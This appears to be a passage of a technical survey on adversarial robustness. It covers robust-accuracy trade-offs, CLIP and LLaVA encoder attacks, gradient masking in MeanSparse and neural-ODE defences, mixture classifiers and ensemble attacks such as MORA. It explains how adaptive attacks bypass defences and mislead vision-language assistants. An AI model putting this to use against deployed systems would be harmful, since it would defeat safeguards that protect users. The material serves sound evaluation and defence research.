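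*VanillaBench*, a July 2026 paper by Niklas Bunzel, measures that loss for 186 models from four RobustBench tables. For each robust model m with clean accuracy a, Bunzel subtracts the clean accuracy r of an ordinary reference model:

$$\Delta_{\mathrm{clean}}(m, r) = a_m - r$$

The result depends heavily on the reference r. The four references are the best ordinary model on Papers with Code, a site that collects published results; the median model there; the best ordinary model up to the year the robust one appeared; and an ordinary network with the same architecture. The table shows how many percentage points the robust models fall short on average. The final column covers only the model with the highest AutoAttack score in each group.

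| Benchmark and limit | Robust models | Behind best ordinary model | Behind median ordinary model | Behind same architecture | Most robust model, behind best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, 0.5 | 20 | 7.7 | 7.1 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 98 | 12.0 | 11.4 | 7.9 | 5.9 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞, 4/255 | 30 | 17.9 | 9.5 | 8.5 | 12.2 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 38 | 29.5 | 24.3 | 14.0 | 21.0 |

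Whether a robust network is compared with the best or the median ordinary model matters most on ImageNet. The most robust network there classifies 78.8% of unaltered images correctly, 12.2 points behind the best ordinary model and 3.8 behind the median one. The 12.2-point gap is the relevant figure for choosing among all available classifiers. It doesn't isolate the effect of adversarial training, because the best ordinary models also differ in design, so measuring that effect requires the same-architecture comparison.

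For 94 of the robust models in that comparison, Bunzel found no published accuracy for an ordinary network of exactly the same architecture and substituted a related one. The table leaves those models out, so the CIFAR-100 average includes only ten models and the ℓ2 average only nine. About a quarter of the robust CIFAR-10 models in the 8/255 group trained on extra data. An ordinary network trained on the same data might be more accurate than the reference, in which case the true loss of accuracy would be larger.

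A gap of a few percentage points in accuracy can mean many more mistakes. On CIFAR-10, the most robust model misclassifies 64 of every 1,000 unaltered images, while the best ordinary model misclassifies five. A service that is rarely attacked would make about thirteen times as many everyday errors if it used the robust model.

### Larger models, better data and the accuracy gap

These averages include old and small networks, and larger models and better data may have narrowed the gap since. The yearly figures in *VanillaBench* partly support this. On ImageNet, the robust models published in 2020 had a mean clean accuracy of 60.25%, about 30 points behind the best ordinary model of the time. By 2024 the mean had risen to 77.35% and the gap had shrunk to just under 14 points. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the gap fell from 14.9 points in 2020 to 6.3 in 2023, then widened to 8.1 in 2024.

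The gap has narrowed partly because the best ordinary score on CIFAR-10 has been 99.50% since 2020, which leaves almost no room for improvement, while the robust models had much more room to improve. The yearly means also depend on which models people submitted. In 2018 the CIFAR-10 gap was only 6.4 points, because the best ordinary model in the comparison scored 93.57%.

The gap is harder to dismiss on CIFAR-100, where the ten most robust models average 74.87% on unaltered images, still 21 points below the best ordinary model. Across all four groups, only two robust models beat the ordinary network matched to them, each by about 0.4 points. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the system that comes closest to the best ordinary model mixes a robust classifier with an ordinary one, and it is still 4.3 points behind. The objection is therefore right that the gap has narrowed, and on ImageNet the improvement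 is large, but robust models are still usually less accurate on unaltered images.

### Why protection against one change need not cover another

A limit in one norm permits changes that a limit in another forbids. The ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 caps the change to each value at 8 brightness levels. Under an ℓ2 limit of 0.5, an attacker who changes every value in a CIFAR-10 image equally can move each by only about 2 levels, but one who changes a single value can move it by 127. The ℓ1 norm adds up the sizes of all the changes, so a limit of 10 would let an attacker switch ten values from zero to full brightness. Training only on ℓ∞ attacks never exposes a network to such large changes in individual values.

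Training can even favour the wrong kind of network. In a linear model with weights w, the most an attacker can shift the output is

$$\varepsilon_\infty \sum_i |w_i| \;\;\text{under } \ell_\infty, \qquad \varepsilon_1 \max_i |w_i| \;\;\text{under } \ell_1$$

A linear model's sensitivity to ℓ∞ attacks depends on the sum of its absolute weights. A model with a single weight of 0.5 is therefore half as sensitive as one with 100 weights of 0.01, which sum to 1, and training against ℓ∞ attacks would favour it. But sensitivity to ℓ1 attacks depends on the largest absolute weight, so the model with the single weight is 50 times as sensitive to those. Deep networks aren't linear, so this only suggests what might happen to them.

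Tests on deep networks point the same way. Talluri (2026), in *AUTO-ART*, took ten networks from RobustBench's CIFAR-10 table for 8/255, with robust accuracies between 43% and 71%, and attacked them under several norms. The ℓ∞ attacks were the one-step gradient attack, PGD and APGD. For ℓ2, Talluri used the Carlini-Wagner attack and DeepFool, which both search for a small change that alters the label, and for ℓ1 an attack known as EAD. Robust accuracy averaged over the norms was 12.3 points below the ℓ∞ figure, and under each network's worst norm it was 23.5 points below. The worst norm was ℓ1. (The abstract gives 23.5 points as the gap between average and worst-case robustness, but the results put that gap at 11.2.)

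The exact sizes of these drops are less reliable than their direction. They depend on how much change each norm allows, and Talluri tried ℓ1 limits from 1 to 10, a range wide enough to make the same network look fairly safe or helpless. The tests were also run by one researcher on one dataset. However, older evidence supports the same conclusion. MultiRobustBench (2023), which Talluri summarises, tested 16 models against nine attacks at 20 strengths each. Against the worst attack, the models did worse than random guessing. As a remedy, Talluri proposes training against several norms and concentrating on whichever currently does the most damage, but has not yet tried it.

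Norms are a poor measure of some changes to an image. A semi-transparent pattern over a photograph changes many pixel values by a large amount, yet people can still see what is in the picture. Zimmerli and colleagues fine-tuned three copies of ResNet50, an ordinary classifier, on training sets in which half the images had such patterns over them. The networks learned to cope with patterns of other shapes, sizes and rotations, but not with new colours, even though a person would hardly count a new colour as a different attack.

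### Whether more training data gives broader protection

If training against particular attacks protects too narrowly, a network that has seen far more of the world might do better. Zimmerli and colleagues tested this with their 36 image models. Besides two families of geometric patterns, they used random shifts in colour and contrast, manipulations involving everyday objects, common corruptions, and artistic renditions of the same subjects. They counted how often an attack made a model misclassify an image that it had previously got right. Larger datasets went with lower success rates, but also with larger models. With ASR for the success rate in per cent, averaged over the six types of attack, D for the number of training images and N for the number of parameters, a fit that separates the two effects gives

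$$\mathrm{ASR} = 137.67 - 0.46 \log_{10} D - 12.53 \log_{10} N$$

By this formula, ten times as much data lowers the success rate by less than half a point. The estimate was about 3 points before the effect of size was separated from that of data, so most of the apparent benefit of data came from size.

Zimmerli and colleagues conclude that the quality of the data matters more than the quantity. Their best example is DINOv2, a family of models trained on 142 million carefully selected, unlabelled images. Attacks succeeded least often against its largest model, 10.3% of the time. Two models from another family, SigLIP, came close, but they had trained on about 155 times as many images. Several models trained on loosely filtered web data did worse than the trend predicts.

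This result is suggestive, but it doesn't isolate the effect of data quality. DINOv2 also uses a different training method from the models it beat, and among models with the same CLIP architecture, those trained on more data were almost always more robust. The study also didn't include gradient-based attacks. A model that is accurate on colour-shifted images and drawings could still have a robust accuracy near zero under AutoAttack, as ordinary networks usually do.

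### Image encoders for vision-language models

Adversarial training has reached larger systems mostly through CLIP, a model trained on more than 400 million images with accompanying text to convert a picture and its description into similar lists of numbers. CLIP can classify a picture by finding the class name whose numbers are closest to the picture's. Other models also use its image encoder, the half that processes pictures. LLaVA, an open assistant that answers questions about images, joins this encoder to a language model, so an attack on the encoder can mislead the whole assistant.

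Most researchers fine-tune the finished encoder on attacked images. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025) credits TeCoA as the first such method. TeCoA trains the encoder to match attacked images with the text of their class names. FARE instead keeps the encoder's output close to that of the original CLIP, so a developer can put the new encoder into an existing LLaVA. *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model* (2026) still swaps encoders in this way.

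Fine-tuning has its own drawbacks. It often uses a classification dataset, which is very different from the captions CLIP learned from. According to *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026), this weakens the encoder and limits how far its robustness carries over to other data. *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (2026) compared robust and ordinary CLIP on natural variations that are hard for models, in classification, segmentation and question answering, and the robust version did worse in most cases. Robust image encoders also leave CLIP's text encoder vulnerable, as Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025) point out in *Robustness in Both Domains*. They fine-tuned the text encoder against altered text and kept the performance of the robust image encoder.

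A more compute-intensive approach is to train the encoder on attacked images from the start, as it learns from web-scale pairs of images and text. In *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026) built LLaVA around several encoders. They attacked each version with full access to its weights and perturbations of up to 8/255, using 500 images from each of six datasets. Captioning is scored with CIDEr, which measures how closely a caption matches those written by people and can exceed 100. The question-answering figures are percentages.

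| Image encoder in LLaVA | Captions, unaltered | Captions, attacked | Questions, unaltered | Questions, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP | 100.3 | 1.1 | 54.5 | 0 |
| Adversarial training on ImageNet only | 54.3 | 7.3 | 36.6 | 10.1 |
| FARE | 87.6 | 13.0 | 48.5 | 14.2 |
| AdvXLCLIP-L (web-scale adversarial training) | 96.1 | 41.6 | 51.9 | 25.9 |
| AdvXLCLIP-L, with LLaVA also trained on attacked images | 92.1 | 43.5 | 49.4 | 30.2 |

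AdvXLCLIP-L is the same size as the ordinary CLIP encoder and, on unaltered pictures, scores only about 4 points lower in captioning and 3 in question answering. This is stronger evidence than any of the CIFAR-10 figures that data can shrink the accuracy gap. The encoder trained only on ImageNet did badly even on unaltered pictures, so its robustness as a classifier was of little use for describing images. Even with the best encoder, an attack removes more than half of the captioning score.

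The order of training matters too. When Malik and colleagues kept the ordinary CLIP encoder and trained the rest of LLaVA on attacked images, its captioning score on unaltered images fell from 100.3 to 54.8, and its scores on attacked images were still zero. The language model apparently cannot compensate for an encoder that misrepresents the image.

Malik and colleagues ran APGD against several correct captions or answers per image, then repeated the attack at higher numerical precision on the images where it had failed. A single APGD run would have made FARE look much more robust, with a captioning score under attack of 39.0 instead of 13.0. Other teams trained the AdvXLCLIP encoders, so this is an independent test of them. The last row of the table is Malik and colleagues' own defence, which no outside team has tested.

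Zhang and colleagues attacked commercial assistants and found that they are still easy to mislead. Prominent text made the attacks harder, probably because the assistants read text well. Some of the altered images also looked slightly odd to a careful viewer. The study tested products rather than encoders like AdvXLCLIP, so it doesn't show how much such an encoder would help.

Its argument about defences applies to both, though. An attacker can try several versions of an image in private and publish only one that works. Against a system that resists 95% of attempts, an attacker who makes 14 independent attempts has a better than even chance of succeeding at least once.

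## Components added to an adversarially trained model

Adversarially training a large network takes a lot of compute, so researchers have tried to improve already trained networks with additions that need much less. Some add an operation inside the network to counteract the attacker's changes to the input, and claim higher robust accuracy. Others leave the network unchanged and combine its output with that of an ordinary, more accurate classifier, mainly to recover some of the clean accuracy lost in adversarial training. On RobustBench, stronger attacks have eliminated the gains from the added operations. The claims made for combined classifiers are more modest and their figures have barely changed, but RobustBench lists no independent adaptive attacks on them.

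### MeanSparse

A convolutional network turns an image into many channels, each a grid of numbers that records where some pattern occurs. In a typical channel, the most common values lie close to the channel's average. Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2024), in *MeanSparse*, reason that such common values carry little information about the class, although an attacker can still exploit small changes to them. MeanSparse therefore replaces every value close to the average with the average itself. For a value a in a channel with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the output is

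$$a_{\mathrm{out}} = \begin{cases} \mu & \text{if } |a-\mu| \le \alpha\sigma \\ a & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where α sets the width of the band. Amini and colleagues freeze the network's weights, run the training set through it once to measure μ and σ for each channel, and insert the operation before every activation function. They then try several values of α and keep the one that raises robust accuracy most without much loss of clean accuracy. Measuring a large CIFAR-10 network takes less than two minutes on one GPU. On one such network, α = 0.25 lowered clean accuracy only from 93.27% to 93.24%, while α = 0.5 lowered it to 92.37%.

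Suppose a channel has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1, and α is 0.25. The band then runs from 0.25 to 0.75. A value of 0.60 becomes 0.50, even if an attacker first raises it to 0.70. If the attacker raises it to 0.76, it stays at 0.76.

Inside the band the output is constant, so its derivative is zero. The gradient that reaches a pixel is a sum over all the paths through the network. Each path contributes a product of derivatives, so a single zero makes its contribution zero. The gradient therefore gives an attack no information about the values inside the band, even though raising 0.60 to 0.76 would change the output by 0.26, more than the change in the input. Amini and colleagues add the operation after training because the zero derivatives would also interfere with training, and they acknowledge that it masks gradients.

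MeanSparse raises robust accuracy under AutoAttack. To show that masking did not explain the gains, Amini and colleagues ran two further tests on ResNet-18, a much smaller network. One used the gradient-free Square Attack, which left 57.37% of images correctly classified without MeanSparse and 60.30% with it, at α = 0.2. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because Square Attack had already missed many adversarial examples that gradient attacks found on the unmodified network. Small changes inside the band also don't help guide the attack, since they have no effect on the correct class's score.

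The other test was an adaptive attack, which maximises

$$\mathrm{CE}\big(f(x+\delta),y\big) - \lambda \sum_i \big\| m_i \odot (z_i - z_i^{\delta}) \big\|$$

CE is the cross-entropy loss. The values entering the i-th MeanSparse operation are z for the original image and z^δ for the altered one. The mask m is 1 for values inside the band on the original image and 0 for the rest. The penalty, weighted by λ, discourages changes that MeanSparse would erase. At α = 0.2, accuracy was 53.89% under plain PGD and 53.56% under this attack, which is two points above the unmodified network's 51.56%.

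But the penalty steers the attack away from the blocked values without restoring the missing gradients, so the attacker still doesn't know how to push those values out of the band. BPDA provides that information by ignoring the operation when it computes the gradient.

### The neural-ODE layer

Kang, Ding and colleagues (2021), in *Stable Neural ODE with Lyapunov-Stable Equilibrium Points for Defending Against Adversarial Attacks*, add a layer near the end of the network. It takes the features z(0) computed by the earlier layers and lets them move for a time T according to an ordinary differential equation (ODE),

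$$\frac{dz}{dt} = f(z)$$

where f is a small trained network. The final layer then reads the class from z(T). Training places the features close to stable equilibria, which are points where the movement stops and to which nearby points return. A small shift caused by an attacker should therefore die away before it reaches the final layer.

The simplest case has one feature and one equilibrium z*, with f(z) = −(z − z*). The solution is

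$$z(T) - z^* = e^{-T}\,\big(z(0) - z^*\big)$$

With T = 5, the value Kang and colleagues used in most tests, less than 1% of the attacker's shift survives. The gradient shrinks by the same factor, which matters if a permitted change can move the features out of the right region. A classifier needs several equilibria, and somewhere between two of them is a border beyond which the features flow to the wrong one. Close to an equilibrium, the gradient is too small to help an attack much in finding that border. The theory implies that some neighbourhood of a stable equilibrium is safe, but not that it is large enough to contain the effect of an 8/255 change to the image.

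Kang and colleagues added their layer to a network trained with TRADES and ran AutoAttack on it, with changes of up to 8/255. The figures are the percentages of CIFAR-10 images still classified correctly.

| Attack | TRADES network | With the neural-ODE layer |
|---|---|---|
| APGD-CE | 56.08 | 70.90 |
| Targeted APGD-DLR | 53.70 | 64.15 |
| Targeted FAB | 54.18 | 82.92 |
| Square Attack | 59.12 | 62.21 |
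| All four | 53.69 | 57.76 |

Square Attack, which is black-box, was the weakest of the four attacks on the original network and the strongest after the layer was added. Three years earlier, Athalye and colleagues had listed black-box attacks outperforming white-box ones as one symptom of gradient masking.

Another symptom appeared in a test on a CIFAR-10 network without adversarial training, at a much larger perturbation limit of 0.1 (about 25/255). PGD run directly on the defended network left 55.59% of images correctly classified, but adversarial examples made on a separate ResNet-18 left only 34%. Kang and colleagues named gradient masking as a possible reason.

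Their largest gain also looks suspicious. On CIFAR-100, with ℓ2 changes of up to 0.5 and again no adversarial training, accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 4.33% to 78.80% when the integration time T increased from 6 to 8. Such a small increase in T is unlikely to make a fragile network that robust. More plausibly, the gradients became too small for the attacks to use.

### What stronger attacks found

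RobustBench lists complete models with each of these additions. The table compares them with their base models, using the best known robust accuracy for each base. The network in the first row is from Bartoldson and colleagues, and the one in the third row is from Wang and colleagues. All figures are percentages for ℓ∞ changes of up to 8/255.

| Addition | Benchmark | Base model | Base model alone | With addition, AutoAttack | With addition, best known |
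|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse | CIFAR-10 | WideResNet-94-16 | 73.71 | 75.28 | 73.10 |
| MeanSparse | CIFAR-10 | RaWideResNet-70-16 | 71.07 | 72.08 | 68.94 |
| MeanSparse | CIFAR-100 | WideResNet-70-16 | 42.66 | 44.78 | 42.25 |
| Neural-ODE layer | CIFAR-10 | WideResNet-70-16 (2021) | 66.56 | 71.28 | 64.20 |

The additions appear to improve scores by 1.0 to 4.7 points when the models are tested only with AutoAttack, but all four models score below their base models under stronger attacks.

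The lower MeanSparse figures come from both versions of APGD combined with BPDA. For the neural-ODE layer, the tester ran APGD on the base model, whose gradients are ordinary, and then tested the altered images on the complete model. BPDA and transfer both bypass the added component during the search, but an image counts only if the complete, unmodified model misclassifies it. Each one is therefore a genuine adversarial example within the limit that AutoAttack missed. The additions hid adversarial examples from the gradient attacks without removing them, so the apparent gains came from gradient masking.

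Using BPDA on the additions did not make their test harsher than the one their base models faced. BPDA only replaces the derivative of a component whose own derivative is missing or unhelpful to the attack. On a base model without such a component, APGD with BPDA is the same as plain APGD, which AutoAttack already includes.

It is less certain that the additions do harm, because all these figures are upper bounds and a gap of 0.4 points is only 41 of 10,000 test images. The drops of more than two points are stronger evidence of harm. In MeanSparse, the jump at the edge of the band could be responsible, since it can turn a small shift into a larger one.

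RobustBench does not list who ran the attacks that lowered these four figures. Elsewhere in its tables, results from the paper that introduced the defence are marked "original evaluation", but these entries have no such mark. Amini and colleagues' gains on ImageNet (from 59.56% to 62.12%) and against ℓ2 changes on CIFAR-10 (from 84.97% to 87.28%) come from the same operation under AutoAttack, so they are equally suspect. The operation did little on its own in their tests, where an ordinarily trained ResNet-18 reached at most 0.01% robust accuracy at 8/255.

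### Mixing a robust network with an accurate one

Mixing starts from a more modest aim. Bai, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Improving the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-Off of Classifiers via Adaptive Smoothing*, run an ordinary classifier and an adversarially trained one on the same image and average their probabilities. If g is the accurate network's probability for class i and h is the robust network's, the mixture gives that class

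$$p_i(x) = (1-\alpha)\,g_i(x) + \alpha\,h_i(x)$$

Here α is the weight on the robust network and is unrelated to the α in MeanSparse. The model predicts the class with the highest p. Bai and colleagues output the logarithm of p because standard attacks are designed for logits, and giving them probabilities can itself mask gradients. Taking the logarithm does not change the predicted class.

Adding a network that is accurate on unaltered images can help even if its robust accuracy is close to zero, because the mixture depends on the robust network's margin, the gap between its highest and second-highest probabilities. Adversarially trained networks tend to have a large margin when they are right, even under attack, and a small one when they are wrong, even on unaltered images. The accurate network can therefore correct many of the robust network's mistakes on unaltered images without being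 able to change its correct predictions under attack.

Suppose an unaltered photograph shows a cat. The robust network wrongly gives dog 0.45 and cat 0.35, while the accurate network gives cat 0.98 and dog 0.01. With α = 0.6, cat gets 0.4 × 0.98 + 0.6 × 0.35 = 0.60 and dog gets 0.27, so the mixture classifies the photograph correctly.

### The margin that protects a prediction

Bai and colleagues proved how large the robust network's margin must be for an attack to fail. Let y be the class that the robust network predicts and i any other class. On an altered image, the mixture's lead for y over i is

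$$p_y - p_i = (1-\alpha)(g_y - g_i) + \alpha(h_y - h_i)$$

At worst, the attacker makes the accurate network completely certain of class i, so its difference is −1. Let m be the smallest margin to which any permitted change can reduce the robust network. Then

$$p_y - p_i \;\ge\; -(1-\alpha) + \alpha m$$

The right-hand side is zero or more exactly when

$$m \;\ge\; \frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}$$

While the margin stays at or above that value, no attack can make another class overtake y, whatever happens to the accurate network. (Exactly at the threshold, the worst case is a tie.)

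With α = 0.6, the threshold is 0.4/0.6, or 0.667. Suppose an attack makes the accurate network assign a probability of 1 to dog for an image of a cat. If the robust network still gives cat 0.80 and dog 0.10, its margin is 0.70, and the combined probabilities are 0.48 for cat and 0.46 for dog. If it gives cat 0.75 and dog 0.15, its margin is 0.60, and the combined probabilities are 0.45 for cat and 0.49 for dog. Raising α to 0.9 lowers the threshold to 0.111 but leaves the accurate network little influence on ordinary images. At α = 0.5 the robust network would need a margin of 1, and at lower values of α the accurate network can override it whatever its margin.

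Bai and colleagues mix probabilities instead of logits for the same reason. Because a probability cannot exceed 1, the accurate network can add at most 1 − α to a wrong class when an attack fools it, whereas logits have no upper limit.

The result covers every attack, including adaptive ones, but only if the robust network keeps its margin under every permitted change. Testers can only estimate the smallest margin of an adversarially trained network, and they do so by attacking it.

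A certificate requires a proven limit on how fast the robust network's probabilities can change. If none of them can change by more than L per unit of change in the image, the mixture's prediction is safe within a distance of

$$r = \min_{i \ne y}\; \frac{\alpha\,(h_y - h_i) - (1-\alpha)}{2\alpha L}$$

where the probabilities are those for the unaltered image. With a margin of 0.9 and α = 0.6, r is about 0.12/L. The robust network alone would be safe within 0.45/L, so this mixture keeps only about a quarter of the certified distance.

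### MixedNUTS

In the mixture, a robust network is most useful if its margins are very large when it is right and very small when it is wrong. Bai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *MixedNUTS*, increase that difference without retraining either network. They first standardise the robust network's logits for each image to a mean of zero and a variance of one. They then add a constant c and apply GELU, a smooth function that pulls negative values towards zero and leaves large positive ones almost unchanged. Calling the result u, the new logit is

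$$s \cdot |u|^{p} \cdot \mathrm{sgn}(u)$$

where s is a scaling factor and p an exponent. Suppose p is 3. Values of 2 and 1 become 8 and 1, so a lead of 1 grows to 7. Values of 0.6 and 0.5 become 0.216 and 0.125, so a narrow lead shrinks slightly. The transformation almost never changes which class comes first.

The method also replaces the accurate network's probabilities with 1 for its first choice and 0 for everything else. Ordinary networks are often extremely confident when an attack has fooled them, so their confidence doesn't indicate whether they are right. The replacement also simplifies the rule for disagreements. The robust network's choice is used if the robust network gives it a probability more than (1−α)/α higher than it gives the accurate network's choice. Otherwise, the accurate network's choice is used.

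Choosing α then means choosing that threshold. Bai and colleagues attack the robust network once and record its margins on the attacked images that it still gets right. For each of 512 combinations of s, p and c, they set the threshold so that a fixed share of those margins lies above it. The accurate network cannot correct the robust network's errors on unaltered images when their margins are above the threshold, so they keep the combination that leaves the fewest such errors. Once the attack has finished, the search takes less than ten seconds on a laptop.

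### Choosing the weight for each image

A fixed α gives the two networks the same weights on every image, but the accurate network should get more weight on unaltered images and the robust network more on attacked ones. The full version of adaptive smoothing therefore uses a third network, the mixing network, to choose α for each image. Bai and colleagues proved that under mild conditions a perfect rule exists, which sets α to 0 when the accurate network is right and to 1 when it is wrong. Applying that rule requires knowing the right answer, so a real mixing network has to predict from the image whether it was attacked.

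The mixing network gives an attacker a new target. If an altered image makes it choose a low α, the accurate network determines the output, and that network's robust accuracy is close to zero. Bai and colleagues adapted the mixing network from a detector of adversarial examples that other researchers had already bypassed by attacking the classifier and detector together. Setting a minimum value for α would restore the margin guarantee, because a higher α only lowers the threshold. Bai and colleagues mention this as an option for anyone who wants a certificate.

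### Accuracy gained and robustness lost

For both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, RobustBench lists the robust half of both systems as a WideResNet-70-16 trained with 50 million synthetic images. Wang and colleagues' networks match this description. The robust accuracy shown is the best known figure, in per cent.

| System | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, robust | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
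| Wang and colleagues' network alone | 93.25 | 70.69 | 75.22 | 42.66 |
| MixedNUTS | 95.19 | 69.71 | 83.08 | 41.80 |
| Adaptive smoothing | 95.23 | 68.06 | 85.21 | 38.72 |

(For MixedNUTS on CIFAR-10, the robust half may instead be the similar RaWideResNet-70-16, which scores 93.27% and 71.07%. The loss of robust accuracy would then be 1.4 points instead of 1.0.)

Whether the exchange is worthwhile depends on how often attacks occur. If a share q of the inputs are attacks and every mistake costs the same, the mixture makes fewer mistakes than the robust network alone as long as

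$$q < \frac{\text{gain in clean accuracy}}{\text{gain in clean accuracy} + \text{loss of robust accuracy}}$$

This limit is about 66% on CIFAR-10 and 90% on CIFAR-100 for MixedNUTS, and about 43% and 72% for adaptive smoothing. Attacks would make up a far smaller share of the inputs to most services, so both mixtures seem worthwhile if their robust accuracies are real. A service where one successful attack does great damage would need to give more weight to mistakes on attacked inputs.

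### Who has tested the mixtures

The accurate network in MixedNUTS outputs exactly 0 or 1, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere, which creates the same difficulty as MeanSparse's flat band. Bai and colleagues therefore ran a version of AutoAttack adapted to their system. It lowered robust accuracy from 70.08% under standard AutoAttack to 69.71% on CIFAR-10, and from 41.91% to 41.80% on CIFAR-100. RobustBench attributes both lower figures to Bai and colleagues' own evaluation and records no adaptive attack on MixedNUTS by anyone else.

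There are reasons to expect the figures in MixedNUTS to hold approximately. MixedNUTS does not claim to be more robust than its robust network. By the margin argument, its robust accuracy cannot fall below the share of images that the robust network classifies correctly by a large enough margin. To lower the figure much, an attacker would have to find much smaller margins than the paper's attack did, on a robust network whose gradients are ordinary. The transformation flattens some of those gradients, but an attacker can target the original logits instead, which rank the classes in almost the same order.

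Bai, Anderson and colleagues attacked their own defence, adaptive smoothing, in four ways. They ran 20-step PGD without and then with the mixing network's gradients, AutoAttack with all the gradients, and a version of AutoAttack with an extra loss that pushes α down. They found that the mixing network resists the kinds of attack it was trained on, which is a narrower claim than general robustness. They state in the code's documentation that RobustBench verified the results. RobustBench lists the same figure for standard AutoAttack and for the best known attack, so it records no successful adaptive attack by anyone else.

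Another team tested the mixture against kinds of change that its robust half had not trained on, and Bai and colleagues report that it was more robust to them than the robust network alone. This is useful evidence about unfamiliar changes, but it doesn't settle whether an attack designed for the mixing network would succeed. Adaptive smoothing's figures are therefore less reliable than those of MixedNUTS, whose fixed α an attacker cannot alter.

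## Ensembles of several networks

MixedNUTS and adaptive smoothing combine two networks with different strengths. More commonly, an ensemble combines several networks trained for the same task, in the hope that an altered image that fools one won't fool the others. Whether this works depends on how often the networks fail on the same input, and an attacker who can see all of them can search for such inputs.

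### When combining helps

Suppose two defences fail on shares p₁ and p₂ of the attacked inputs, and the combined system fails only when both do. Its failure rate, the rate of joint failure, is

$$P(\text{both fail}) = p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

where ρ is the correlation between the two defences' failures. If ρ is 0, one defence fails no more often on the inputs that defeat the other than on the rest. With p₁ = p₂ = 0.2, the square root equals 0.16. The joint failure rate is then 4% for independent failures and 13.6% for ρ = 0.6. At ρ = 1 it is 20%, and the second defence adds nothing. The formula applies to any two safeguards, including filters around a language model.

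An ensemble of classifiers usually does worse than this, because it can fail while some of its members are still right. If the ensemble averages its members' probabilities, a confidently wrong member can outweigh one that is narrowly right.

A value of ρ measured on test data is reliable when faults are random, but it no longer applies when an attacker chooses the inputs after seeing the ensemble's members. For a given image, some permitted changes fool the first network and some fool the second. Testing each network separately shows only whether such changes exist for that network. An attacker who sees both networks searches for a single change that fools both, and this search raises ρ however independent the networks looked in separate tests.

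A simple model suggests that changes that fool several networks at once aren't hard to find. Suppose M networks respond linearly to small changes, and the gradients of their losses have equal length and are at right angles to one another. Under an ℓ2 limit, an attacker who follows one gradient raises that network's loss at the full rate, while an attacker who follows the sum of all M gradients raises every network's loss at 1/√M of that rate. Raising every network's loss by as much as the first attacker raises one therefore takes a change only √M times as large, which is about 1.7 times for three networks and 2.8 times for eight. Gradients that point in opposite directions would protect better, but no more than two can all be exact opposites of one another. Among eight gradients, at least one pair must have a cosine similarity of −1/7 or more, which means an angle of at most about 98°.

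### Training the members to differ

Most ensemble defences add a term to the training loss that rewards differences among the members, and they vary in what should differ:

- ADP (adaptive diversity promoting, 2019) works on the predictions. All members should put the correct class first, but training pushes them to spread the remaining probability differently. On a photograph of a cat, one member might rank dog second and another frog, so a change that favours dog does less damage to the second.
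- GAL (gradient alignment loss, 2019) lowers the cosine similarity between the members' gradients.
- TRS (transferability reduced smooth, 2021) does the same and also penalises large gradients. Its designers proved bounds indicating that adversarial examples transfer poorly between networks only if the networks are smooth as well as different.
- DVERGE (2020) trains each member on adversarial examples made for the others, so that a feature that fools one member should no longer fool the rest.

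A later method, interactive global adversarial training or iGAT, can be added to any of these. Deng and Mu, in *Understanding and Improving Ensemble Adversarial Defense*, start from the observation that diversity training leaves some inputs that every member handles badly. They look for such inputs by running PGD on the whole ensemble, and then divide the resulting adversarial examples among the members. The full loss is

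$$\mathbb{E}_{D}\big[L_E(x,y)\big] + \alpha\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{E}_{\tilde D_i}\big[\mathrm{CE}(h^i(x),y)\big] + \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{D\cup\tilde D}\big[L_R(x,y)\big]$$

D is the set of original training images, D̃ the adversarial examples, and D̃ᵢ the part of them that goes to member i, whose class probabilities are hⁱ. The constants α and β are weights. L_E is the loss of the older method that iGAT extends, and has the general form

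$$L_E(x,y) = \sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathrm{CE}(h^i(x),y) + \omega\,\mathrm{Reg}(h(x)) + \gamma\,\mathrm{Div}(h^1(x),\dots,h^N(x),y)$$

where h is the combined output, Reg is an optional regulariser and Div is the diversity term. The last part is a penalty for mistakes by the ensemble as a whole:

$$L_R(x,y) = -\,e(x)\,\log\Big(1 - \max_{c,\,i} h^i_c(x)\Big)$$

Here e(x) is 1 if the ensemble gets the image wrong and 0 otherwise, so the penalty applies only to mistakes. It grows with the highest probability that any member gives to any class. Deng and Mu mean it to restrain the member that is most confidently wrong, but the maximum also includes the correct class, so it can penalise a member that is confidently right when the other members make the ensemble wrong.

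iGAT tends to give each adversarial example to a member that already handles it relatively well. It ranks the N members by the probability they assign to the correct class and picks the one with rank r with probability 2^(N−r)/(2^N−1). With eight members, the best one receives the example about half the time and the worst 0.4% of the time. This seems the wrong way round, but it worked better in a comparison on CIFAR-10, using iGAT on top of ADP. The rule left 46.25% of images correctly classified under PGD, against 42.60% when the examples went to random members and 41.31% when weak members were favoured.

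### MORA and the figures it lowered

Yu, Gao and Xu (2022) showed in *MORA* that standard attacks miss many adversarial examples for these ensembles. One reason is that the ensembles average their members' probabilities. When a member is almost certain of the correct class, small changes to its raw scores barely change its probabilities, so the ensemble's gradient contains almost no information about how to fool that member. Diversity training also makes the members' gradients partly cancel. For example, three gradients of equal length at 120 degrees to one another average to zero, even if each network would be easy to fool on its own.

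An attack also does not need to fool every member. Against an ensemble of eight, MORA could succeed when only three members were wrong if the ensemble averaged probabilities, or only two if it averaged raw scores.

MORA therefore concentrates on the members whose errors would affect the ensemble most. Let k be the margin of the correct class over the strongest wrong one, for a member m or for the whole ensemble E. The weight of a member is the rate at which the ensemble's margin changes with the member's own:

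$$\lambda_m = \frac{\partial k_E}{\partial k_m}$$

For M members whose probabilities the ensemble averages, this works out as

$$\lambda_m = \frac{1}{M}\,s_j\,(1 + s_y - s_j)$$

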